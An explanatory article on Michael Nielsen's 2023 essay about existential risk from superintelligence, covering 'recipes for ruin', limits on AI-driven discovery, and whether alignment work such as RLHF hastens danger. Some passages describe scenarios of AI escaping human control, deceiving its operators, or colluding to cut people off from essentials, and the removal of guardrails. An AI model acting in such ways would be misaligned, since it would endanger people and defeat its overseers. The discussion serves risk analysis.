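# Michael Nielsen's "Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence" (2023)

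## What is the essay, and what does it claim?

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* is a long essay in which the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that machines far more capable than people could bring about the end of humanity. He published it on his website on 18 September 2023 and made minor revisions ten days later. Nielsen thinks the danger lies mainly in the power people would gain by using such machines, whereas most earlier writers had worried about machines escaping human control. He also argues that practical work to make AI systems safe may bring the danger closer, and that nobody should expect the risk to be decisively proved or refuted.

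### The author

Nielsen first became known for his work in quantum computing, the study of computers that use quantum mechanics. *Projects timeline*, a dated catalogue of his public work, lists his 1998 doctoral dissertation on quantum information and the field's standard graduate textbook, which he wrote with Isaac Chuang in 2000. He later turned to the question of how science itself advances. *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) is about scientists collaborating online, and *A Vision of Metascience* (2022), written with Kanjun Qiu, is about new ways to fund research and choose the people who do it. Some of the 2023 essay's discomfort comes from this later work, because Nielsen had spent years trying to speed up science and now feared what a much faster science might discover. He admits to wondering whether he had been on the wrong team, and adds in a footnote that for now he thinks not.

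Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls writing his first neural network as a teenager and concentrating on the field from 2011 to 2015, when he wrote a free online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of its rival OpenAI, both credit the book with helping to draw them into AI. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined further involvement. The risk of extinction was only one of his reasons, and at the time he thought the danger was probably some way off. He does not claim that he was taking a stand on principle. In 2018 he was sharing a house with the OpenAI researchers Alec Radford and John Schulman when Radford invented GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT. On the front page of his website, *Michael Nielsen's notebook*, he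 now lists existential risk first among his subjects and gives his post as Research Fellow at the Astera Institute.

### The setting and the interview form

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and both stunned Nielsen. He thought GPT-4 was well short of superintelligence but that it made the question of existential risk urgent. He set aside a few weeks to work out what he believed, but spent several months reading and talking with people.

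Nielsen wrote the essay as an imaginary interview, with questions distilled from many conversations. He chose this form after struggling with a conventional essay, because he thought an essay or a paper would imply more confidence than the subject allows. The form also lets him raise objections to his own writing. When the questioner protests that he has given no argument for the risk at all, Nielsen agrees, then explains why a bulletproof argument is the wrong thing to expect.

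One drawback is that Nielsen picks the objections himself, and no opponent gets to press one. In a footnote, he does name three short sceptical pieces, among them Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), and regrets that he could find no work of real depth arguing that the risks of superintelligence are ordinary ones that humanity already knows how to handle. He also thanks 32 people for conversations and expects many of them to disagree with him, perhaps vociferously.

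### The basic terms

The 2023 essay does not formally define artificial superintelligence (ASI), but Nielsen does so in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He defines ASI as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human being at nearly all intellectual tasks. The definition covers only tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and where people are not already near the best possible performance, as they are in noughts and crosses. His example of a narrow version is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed every human player. An ASI would do the same in mathematics, musical composition and most other fields. The definition does not depend on whether ASI develops from today's chatbots or from a quite different design.

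Nielsen (2024) defines an existential risk, or "xrisk", as a threat that could plausibly kill every human being. Other writers also include catastrophes that are equally irreversible. Physicists investigated one possible existential risk in 1946, when they calculated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) uses the term more loosely, as shorthand that also covers catastrophic risks, meaning events that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but leave survivors. The distinction matters for judging his arguments, because several of them support the risk of catastrophe more firmly than the risk of extinction.

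Alignment work is technical work to make AI systems do what their makers or users intend and refuse what people judge harmful, such as a request for help with a poisoning. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer they rate highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, which were often offensive. Guardrails are the limits that such training leaves in a model and any that its makers add from outside, such as a filter that blocks a harmful reply before the user sees it.

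Something is dual use if it can serve both good and harmful ends. Nielsen's recurring example is quantum mechanics, which underlies modern computing and much of molecular biology but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He argues that this was not bad luck, because deep understanding makes the world easier to control in a very general way, and people can use that control for good or harm. If he is right, nobody can get the benefits of a superintelligent science without the dangers. Most of the essay rests on this premise.

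### Nielsen's position

Nielsen believes there is an existential risk from ASI. He has no strong feelings about how large the risk is, except that it is large enough to deserve very serious attention. He doesn't put a number on it because he thinks the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make.

Nielsen believes that humanity can build ASI and will probably do so within three decades, perhaps much sooner, unless there is a disaster or a major effort to slow down. In a footnote he gives the range as a few years to a few decades, assuming no great change of attitude among the people who direct technology, no especially restrictive policy in any country active in AI, and no major war. In December 2024 he gave a similar estimate of one to three decades, which he called a "weakly-held guess", with a considerable chance of an earlier or later date. In 2023 he also predicted that companies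 would soon build models combining language with images, video, genetic data and sensor readings. He expected these models to be far more powerful than GPT-4 and increasingly useful for discovering new technologies, but still short of ASI without further ideas.

Nielsen also expects ASI to do enormous good, including advances in medicine, materials and education on the scale of the polio vaccine or larger. He thinks it will likely be both the most dangerous and the most enabling technology humanity has ever developed. Most of the people he knows who are building it want a healthier and more just world, and he expects the harm to come largely as a side effect of their work toward that goal.

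Nielsen differs from many others who fear ASI in how much weight he gives to takeover, the scenario in which a machine with its own goals escapes human control and displaces humanity. He finds such a machine quite plausible, but thinks the scenario gets too much attention, partly because it is dramatic. If a hostile ASI could use some capability to take over the world, he argues, a person with a perfectly obedient ASI could probably use the same capability, or a similar one, to do terrible damage. Proving that machines will obey would therefore leave much of the danger in place. The 2024 essay gives the example of an obedient system serving Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. The argument seems strong for capabilities such as designing a weapon, which work the same way whoever uses them, but weaker for capabilities that belong to a machine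 acting for itself, such as deceiving its own operators over a long period. People who worry chiefly about takeover usually have the latter kind in mind.

### From optimism to worry

Nielsen was not a natural pessimist about technology when he came to the subject, although as a boy in the 1980s he worried about nuclear war, acid rain, overpopulation and the ozone hole. At about fourteen he read *The Cold and the Dark*, a book on the consequences of a large nuclear war, and came to think such a war was likely. In his twenties he noticed that many of the worst predictions had not come true.

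Nielsen gives most space to the "population bomb", the fear that exponential population growth would end in calamity, which Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book of that name had stoked. Urbanization, birth control and better food production mostly solved the problem, and many people now worry about falling populations instead. The ozone hole is a similar case. In *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* (Sina, 2025), an interview for the podcast *Into the Bytecode*, Nielsen recalls how prominent a concern the hole was in Australia, where he grew up and where skin cancer is still very common. Governments then agreed to the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals responsible. The ozone layer began to recover, which many people had not thought possible.

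Nielsen concluded from such cases that pessimism often hides a kind of hubris. People confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution", when someone they have never heard of may find one. He already held this view in 2009, when he wrote a short note titled *Pessimism as hubris*, in which he also warned that complacent optimism is just as dangerous.

For decades, Nielsen assumed that some unexpected advance would make the worry about artificial superintelligence obsolete. His neural-network textbook discusses superintelligence briefly and mentions the risk only in passing. AI then progressed, but he saw no comparable progress in addressing the danger. By 2023, the problem seemed to him to be "getting rapidly worse".

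An obvious objection is that the lesson about hubris should apply to ASI too, since Nielsen's failure to see a solution is no evidence that none exists. He accepts this, and he still described himself as an optimist in 2024 and 2026. But the two comforting cases differ in how they were resolved. Population growth slowed largely because of changes people made for other reasons, while the ozone layer recovered because governments took the warning seriously and banned the chemicals that damaged it. Sina told Nielsen that ingenuity works only when people treat each problem as real and work to counter it, and that ASI raises human capabilities in every direction at once. In the 2024 essay, Nielsen responds that without ASI in prospect he would probably leave the dangers of technology to future generations, since people have coped surprisingly well so far, but he doubts that they can cope if the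 problems start arriving much faster.

Nielsen found this change of mind painful, and describes a personal crisis in which he considered a new career, activism against AI, and taking his textbook offline. When asked in 2025 what to do, he told Sina that his instinct was to slow down very strongly, that he could not reason his way out of it, and that he had little hope of a slowdown.

### Four themes and one argument

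Nielsen announces four themes at the start of the essay. The persuasion paradoxes are three reasons strong evidence for or against the risk is hard to present. The alignment dilemma is the choice between doing safety work that may hasten disaster and not doing the only work that could make the systems safe. Recipes for ruin, if any exist, are simple, easily followed ways to end humanity or do world-changing damage. The last theme is the bottlenecks that might limit how much ASI can speed up scientific discovery.

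Nielsen presents these observations separately, but they form a single argument when taken in reverse order. If an ASI can get past some of the bottlenecks on discovery by thinking alone, it may find unsuspected possibilities in existing theories. If those possibilities include recipes for ruin, an ASI may find them, and then only guardrails would keep them from a person willing to use them. The dilemma is that alignment work supplies the guardrails but also makes AI more attractive to customers and investors, and so brings the dangerous systems sooner. A decisive proof would settle whether to continue, but the persuasion paradoxes are his reasons for thinking that one is unlikely to come in time. He acknowledges that each step is conditional. He says recipes for ruin are only one way to look at the problem, and he allows that ASI might transform science without discovering any.

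### What he leaves out

Nielsen says the essay's largest omission is the good that AI could do. He calls it a mistake to discuss only the scenarios in which things go wrong, and says a thorough analysis would need a detailed picture of AI helping humanity to flourish. He had written one short essay on this and had extensive notes, but no integrated account. He notes that if the people worried about AI are wrong, humanity could lose a great deal by slowing it down. The essay doesn't estimate the benefits of AI, so readers can't use it to weigh that loss against the risk. Nielsen also offers no programme of action, and ends by saying he is frustrated that he still doesn't know what to do.

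### His later essays on the subject

Nielsen, in *xrisk*, his own index of writings on existential risk, lists eight pieces after this one:

- 26 November 2023, *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*: he asks whether scientific progress must eventually yield recipes for ruin.
- 29 November 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*: he comments on an attempt by Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to reconcile technical progress with safety.
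- 16 December 2023, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*: he examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that technology will at some point make civilization's devastation extremely likely unless governance changes greatly, and proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis" as an alternative.
- 13 January 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*: he probes ambiguities in Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones.
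- 1 December 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*: he recounts his crisis and asks how a civilization can produce enough safety to match its growing power.
- 14 April 2025, with a postscript of 3 June, *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*: he argues that alignment is a subsidiary goal, and that treating it as the main one has done damage.
- 19 May 2025, *Notes on deep atheism*: he explores the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for a distrust of the universe itself.
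- 17 February 2026, *Which Future?*: he calls for "external alignment", meaning work to make the world outside an AI system safe against what the system makes possible.

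## Could a superintelligence find a cheap way to destroy civilization?

A superintelligence can find a recipe for ruin only if one exists, so Nielsen starts with physics and sets AI aside for now. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month's work build a world-destroying device without arousing suspicion. He then asks what the lowest possible cost would be. The answers depend only on the laws of nature and on what people can already make.

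Nielsen separates the question of whether a recipe for ruin exists from whether a superintelligence could discover it, because arguments about superintelligence tend to get stuck. One person credits the machine with godlike powers, another replies that no machine could have them, and neither asks whether such a recipe is possible at all. Separating the questions lets a sceptic try to show that no such recipe can exist, without needing an opinion about AI. Whether one exists is far from obvious, even to specialists. When Nielsen asked on Twitter what a single electron with an absurdly high energy would do to the Earth, people with relevant expertise in physics disagreed, partly because a good answer might need a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not yet have.

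### Large effects from small causes

Nielsen argues that great destruction need not take a great deal of energy, though many people feel it must. His example is Ice-9, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a fictional form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9. One crystal in the sea would freeze all the oceans without a large source of energy, because Ice-9 only rearranges water into another form with about the same energy.

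Nielsen thinks something a little like the fictional ice-9 has happened. About 2.4 billion years ago, when the atmosphere held only traces of oxygen, some bacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that released it. This gave them a much better supply of energy, but the oxygen very likely poisoned many other forms of life and caused a mass extinction. His everyday example is fire, which sustains itself, spreads quickly and can destroy areas the size of countries. Anyone who had never seen fire would find that description ludicrous. He suggests that fire might have been a recipe for ruin if the air had contained much more oxygen.

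Oxygen changed the whole planet, but very slowly, and fire is quick and cheap to start but burns out, so neither of these real cases is cheap, fast and unstoppable all at once. They are evidence that a small cause can have an enormous effect, but they don't settle whether any process has all three properties.

A common rebuttal is that if Ice-9 were possible, water molecules in the oceans would have formed it by now. Nielsen accepts that this makes Ice-9 unlikely to form by accident in, say, the next thousand years. But he points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of molecules, so billions of years of random motion have tried only a minute fraction of them. A chain of 100 links, each of 20 possible kinds, can take about 10^130 forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.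 A person who understands the material can go straight to the promising arrangements instead of searching at random. Nielsen says dangerous new weapons usually come from this kind of directed search.

The same numbers are also somewhat reassuring. Nielsen thinks most possible technologies will never be discovered, however much intelligence anyone applies. Understanding shortens a search only where a theory indicates where to look. His answer refutes the claim that people would already have found any recipe by chance, but it gives no reason to think that a recipe exists.

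### What an ASI could discover by thinking

Nielsen's intuition is that recipes for ruin exist and that a near-future ASI could find them, though he grants that neither is obvious. He describes three barriers that might slow an ASI down. The intellectual barrier is that some ideas may be too hard even for an ASI. In many problems of design and mathematical proof, an answer is easy to check but very hard to find, so an ASI could be far cleverer than any human and still fall vastly short of the oracle. The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive equipment. To look for the Higgs boson, physicists had to build an enormous particle accelerator, and their ingenuity improved the detectors but couldn't replace the accelerator.

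The most debated barrier is the need for experiments. Some people who fear ASI used to believe it could speed up all of science just by thinking, which experienced scientists called ridiculous. Nielsen thinks how far thinking alone can go depends on how much a field relies on contingent facts, those that could have turned out otherwise had history gone differently. Someone with a perfect theory of everything and unlimited computing power could perhaps work out that DNA is possible, but not that human bodies use it. That fact is a result of evolution and has to be learned by observation. Medicine, climate science and psychology need experiments for the same reason.

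Nielsen once wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out how to make nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun, whose source of power nobody could then explain, was enough to make very large explosions worth considering. Nielsen accepted that a very clever mind can sometimes deduce a lot from little evidence.

Thinking can discover the most where an accurate theory already includes the relevant facts. Physicists predicted Bose–Einstein condensation, in which a very cold gas behaves like a single quantum object, from theory alone. Cryptographers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, from existing ideas about computation. Nielsen calls these emergent phenomena, meaning that they follow from known rules but hardly anyone could have foreseen them from those rules.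 He doesn't know when an ASI will be able to deduce such phenomena. He expects that many are latent in existing theories and that an ASI will eventually find a lot of them, and a recipe for ruin could be among them.

One reader replied on an online forum that an ASI could direct billions of specialized robots as well as think. It could rank possible experiments by how much it would learn from each relative to the cost, run the best ones, update its models and repeat the process. The robots could also make more robots and chips, so the effort would grow exponentially. This is a good answer to a shortage of laboratories and staff, but a weaker one when the experiment itself is slow. The reader's own example was making rats live longer, and studying more rats at once would not make them age faster.

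### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI has since made large discoveries in mathematics, which requires no laboratory. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, which he had developed with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it.

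Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, and they confirmed this one in a day. That is the pattern Nielsen describes for the intellectual barrier, but the barrier was overcome only three years after he wrote. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the proof still lacks a complete human explanation.

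Discoveries in cryptography are closer to what Nielsen fears, because they can break things people rely on. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to weaken short keys in RSA, a widely used system for encrypting and signing data. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, describes a more striking case. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worked largely alone for about 60 hours on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, and found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. For the smallest test version, the work of recovering a secret key fell from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of some 67 million, at a cost of around $100,000 in computing. The flaw was in a published design,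 and the model found it mostly by reasoning. HAWK's designers were able to withdraw the scheme from the US government's selection process, but there would be no such remedy for a dangerous chemical reaction. Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, reports that US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had also disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat.

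Biology has moved more slowly, as Nielsen's account of contingent facts would suggest. In early 2026, Nielsen noted that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and its successors were becoming useful for designing new proteins but still had significant limits. AI did not yet design the protein drugs that rank among the best-selling medicines, though he expected that to change. New drugs must also be tested in patients, because theory alone cannot settle how human bodies will respond. These trials have to show that a drug is safe and effective, but someone who wants to do harm doesn't need to show either, so the slowness of medicine is only limited reassurance about misuse.

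Nielsen also named a specific problem that thinking had not yet solved. In 2023, as far as he knew, nobody could derive the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, from the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, have since derived them from the motion of particles, though not quantum ones. They start with a great many tiny hard balls that obey Newton's laws and bounce off one another without losing energy. The derivation has two steps:

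1. The number of balls N grows and their diameter ε shrinks, while N × ε^(d−1) stays fixed, where d is the number of dimensions (two or three). This keeps the rate of collisions steady and describes a thin gas. In the limit, the balls obey Boltzmann's equation, a statistical law for their positions and velocities.
2. The rate of collisions then grows without bound, and the equations of fluids emerge.

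The mathematician Oscar Lanford completed the first step in 1975, but only for very short times. Deng and colleagues extended it to times long enough to connect with the second step.

Deng and colleagues' result does not settle Nielsen's own example, water. Water is a dense liquid of molecules that attract one another, but the route through Boltzmann's equation leads to the equations of a perfect gas, as *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems* (2026) explains. A similar route from quantum mechanics would begin with a quantum version of Boltzmann's equation, and *The Incompressible Navier-Stokes-Fourier Limits from Boltzmann-Fermi-Dirac Equation for Low Regularity Data* (2025) describes the derivation of that equation from particles as "not yet well-established". Deng and colleagues also knew which equations they were trying to derive, because physicists have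 had the fluid equations since the nineteenth century, whereas an ASI looking for an unsuspected phenomenon would have no such target.

*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem "an incredible accomplishment". That result is a different matter, because the problem takes the equations as given and concerns how their solutions behave.

### From a recipe to a disaster

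Even if a recipe exists, Nielsen sees four hopes, and disaster follows only if all of them fail:

- No recipe for ruin exists.
- If one exists, ASIs cannot develop it.
- If they can, their guardrails keep people from learning it.
- If people learn it anyway, nobody has both the will and the ability to use it.

Nielsen strongly doubts all four. He considers guardrails unstable and easy to remove. As for the will, Nielsen (2025) points to Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. Its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about. By his account, their attacks killed dozens but had limited success by their own standards. He fears that ASI would supply the competence such groups have mostly lacked. He also thinks that a recipe could do great damage even if nobody used it. If mass destruction became as easy as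 buying a gun in much of the United States, he would expect far more surveillance and authoritarian rule, which he calls the optimistic scenario.

An example with invented numbers (not Nielsen's) shows why he worries about wide access. Suppose 1,000 groups have a recipe and each has a 0.1% chance of using it in any year. The chance that at least one uses it in a given year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 groups, it would be about 10%. With 1,000 groups that were each a hundred times less likely to act, it would be about 1%.

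The calculation assumes that the groups have equal chances and act independently, that their chances stay the same throughout the year, and that no defence stops a group from using the recipe. If the groups were not independent, for example because the same police force watched them all or the same shortage of materials held them back, the total would be lower for the same average chance. The example shows that a danger can be very large even when almost everyone who could cause it refrains, but because of these assumptions the 63% is not a forecast.

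### Power and rogue machines

Nielsen (2025) treats the power that ASI confers as the fundamental danger and its escape from control as secondary, because ASI could lead to catastrophe without disobeying anyone. He complains that readers keep taking him to deny that a machine could go rogue. He worries that people who find that idea far-fetched go on to dismiss existential risk altogether. He also argues that enhancing human brains to keep up with machines would not solve the problem, even if no machine ever had goals of its own, because enhanced people would also be better at finding dangerous technologies.

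A reader of that essay objected that a rogue AI would not need a recipe for ruin. Companies might deploy AI widely in robots much like today's and let it run more and more infrastructure, until one day the systems colluded to cut people off from what they need to live. The reader expected the reply that AI itself is the ruinous technology in this case, but thought that was a stretch because a recipe for ruin is supposed to take few resources. Nielsen partly concedes this in his postscript. He says the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive, and so not strictly a recipe for ruin, but he expects cheap ones to follow. By 2026 he was calling loss of control a special case of the broader danger.

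The objection holds for the expensive early systems, which might do damage before cheap ones existed. Another reader argued that control affects how people should avert the risk, even though it may not determine whether the risk exists. Companies and governments can reduce the risk by coordinating ASI's development if people can control it, but they may have to stop building it if people can't. Nielsen's argument shows that control would not be enough for safety, which is a weaker claim than saying control is secondary.

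### How vulnerable is the world?

The broader danger is close to Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. In the wording that Nielsen quotes, the great change in governance that could avert devastation is an exit from the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world where states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

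A recipe for ruin is more extreme than Bostrom's hypothesis requires, because it has to be cheap and easy. His hypothesis could be true because of a technology that only great powers can afford. Bostrom's hypothesis also depends on governance, so a world that contained a recipe might still survive if its institutions were strong enough. Nielsen proposes an opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that dangers of this kind are extremely unlikely to arise even with today's weak governance. In 2023 he considered it an open question which of the two was true. By 2026 he thought it "very likely" that ASI would find recipes for ruin, although he did not claim that anyone had found one yet.

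Nielsen at first thought that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends only on physics and the current level of technology, as the oracle questions imply, but he later came to think that it also depends on the surroundings. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands, each grain thinly coated in inert oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the sands alight across the planet. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and then any of them could do it. Nielsen has made only basic checks, not detailed calculations, so the planet is only an illustration. On Earth the same reaction poses no large-scale risk.

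Defences also matter. One person can start a fire for free, but fires don't destroy modern cities every year, because societies spend heavily to prevent it. Nielsen cites National Fire Protection Association estimates that in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection, nearly five times the roughly $55 billion it lost to fire. People built these defences over millennia, and Nielsen fears that ASI could reveal new dangers much faster than that, including some with no affordable defence.

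Nielsen (2026) therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, and treats the answer as a matter of degree that changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly made world-changing destruction possible for smaller groups with far fewer resources. This version is easier to defend than the claim that a recipe for ruin exists in nature, but it means that to answer Nielsen's original question, the oracle would have to know what defences people had built as well as the physics and technology.

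## Does work on alignment make the danger worse?

Alignment work gives AI systems their guardrails, so it looks like an obvious good, but Nielsen thinks it may bring the danger closer. His argument has four steps:

1. Alignment work makes AI systems polite and reliable enough to sell.
2. Sales attract money, talent and government support, so companies build more powerful systems sooner.
3. Other people remove the guardrails, or use the same ideas to build systems that never had any.
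4. Dangerous capabilities therefore arrive earlier, and the protection against them does not last.

### From Tay to ChatGPT

Nielsen supports the first two steps by contrasting two chatbots. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, and users quickly taught it to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. People could get ChatGPT to do terrible things too, but they had to work harder at it. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he writes, AI would still be getting minor mentions on page 19 of *The New York Times*. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so without those controls there would be no nuclear threat.

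ChatGPT was also far more capable than Tay, and OpenAI offered it free on a simple web page, so the contrast between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The bomb comparison fits alignment work that makes a system do what its user wants, but it is less apt for work that makes a system refuse requests.

People who built the early models have given more direct evidence. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei recalls that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another co-founder adds that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work partly because it thought forecasting AI trends was important. If they remember correctly, safety researchers helped make the models more powerful, as well as easier to sell. But safety work was not behind every advance. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact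 of RLHF research* points out that Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind most chatbots, and that Alec Radford's early GPT work had nothing to do with alignment.

Safety research can also speed up AI by accident. In a 2023 discussion of Anthropic's safety strategy, a reader noted that a Stanford laboratory had designed Hyena, a rival to the transformer that needs less compute, and had credited research into how neural networks work internally. Anthropic replied that it doesn't consider any research area automatically safe to publish, and that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities.

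### How large is the effect?

Nielsen's critics mostly accept that alignment work speeds up AI progress somewhat, but dispute how much. He complains that many people in AI safety treat "capabilities" and "alignment" as opposites when most practical alignment work is both. One forum commenter replied that people who use the two words don't mean that all work is one or the other. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on another forum, grants that alignment is a subset of capabilities if the latter means anything that makes AI more useful, but calls it "a very small subset" compared with faster chips, better software and new network designs. That is a fair point about the amount of research, but a small share could still have made the difference between a product that sold and one that didn't.

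Eight months before Nielsen's essay appeared, Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, responded to the charge that alignment work makes the danger worse. His *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defends his work on the method from 2017 to 2020. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solutions and seen how they fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. He also thinks that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became valuable.

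Christiano adds that holding back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and made progress faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous kind, so he would rather not reach that stage in a rush. In a footnote he added later, partly in response to Nielsen, he makes a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

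Nielsen admired the essay's integrity but thought Christiano was only partly facing up to what he had done. A harsher critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, estimated that ChatGPT alone had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that this would be 2–5% of the critic's own figure for total investment, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have caused a delay of one to four weeks. The critic thought ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and worried even more that it had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

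The closest thing to a test came in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF did make the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Others blamed poor training data. The account of Sydney's training was a guess, so the case is suggestive at best.

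All these figures are guesses too, but even 16 weeks is short compared with Nielsen's forecast of a few years to a few decades until ASI. His claim that RLHF will "considerably hasten" ASI therefore depends on the race that followed, which is harder to measure in weeks, and on what would have happened otherwise. Another commenter argued that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even when it is inevitable, and that one has to weigh a harmful side effect against the benefits. That is right, but timing matters equally for the acceleration. If starting RLHF early helped safety research, it may also have started the race early.

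### Why guardrails may not last

Acceleration would be less worrying if the guardrails held, but Nielsen thinks they are inherently unstable. He compares an elaborate safety scheme to a soup with 123 ingredients that turns deadly if the cook gets any one slightly wrong. People have repeatedly removed the guardrails from models they could modify, and he expects removing them to remain far easier than making a system safe.

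Nielsen thinks the difficulty would remain even if a company built a perfectly safe ASI, because AI systems consist mostly of ideas, and ideas spread. Others would use them with less skill or with a different notion of safety. He notes that his own guardrails would probably be very different from Vladimir Putin's. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the materials are scarce and the plants are expensive, but the cost of building a given AI system falls quickly. OpenAI needed a large team and a lot of money to build GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2023 small groups were getting better results on modest budgets.

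In 2025 Nielsen added a more general argument that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, and builders can check their progress against facts about the world. Alignment depends on a social consensus about what is acceptable, which differs between groups and keeps changing. One reader of Nielsen's essay suggested aligning an ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. This might work for one system, but every other builder would have to adopt the principle too, including those who wanted the technologies.

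Nielsen applies the same reasoning to open source, where developers publish a system for anyone to use and change. He agrees with its advocates that it can counter the power of large technology companies and help with fairness, although those companies sometimes capture open projects. But he thinks the long-run problem is that people will have too much power, and that spreading it more widely makes this worse. In footnotes to the 2025 essay, however, he says he is "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of open-source frontier models, because outsiders can test them more thoroughly than the companies' closed ones. He doesn't explain how this fits with his long-run objection.

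### The alignment dilemma

Someone could accept that alignment work speeds up AI without being worried by it. A person who expects ASI to be harmless would welcome the speed, and a person who expects alignment to succeed might think the work is still worth doing. Nielsen's alignment dilemma is about what to do if ASI is dangerous and alignment is unlikely to succeed. Someone who takes existential risk seriously can do practical alignment work, because humanity has no chance of building safe systems without it. Or they can refuse, because the work hastens an outcome that is almost certainly bad and improves the odds very little, if at all.

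In 2023 Nielsen was "genuinely torn" about whether alignment work makes the danger worse. He disliked the dilemma partly because it divides people who ought to be allies. Refusing the work also makes the problem harder to think about, because researchers learn fastest by testing ideas on real systems, and without that they are left with abstract argument.

One reader who admired the essay but not the dilemma proposed judging research by counting results. A result counts if later researchers build on it or someone applies it to a real system, and it can count for alignment, capabilities, or both. Under this rule, research is worth doing if it raises the overall ratio of alignment results to capability results. Suppose the totals are 10 and 100, a ratio of 0.100. A project that adds one alignment result and nine capability results raises them to 11 and 109, or about 0.101. The project is therefore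 worth doing, even though it adds nine times as many capability results as alignment results. The reader thought almost any alignment research would pass.

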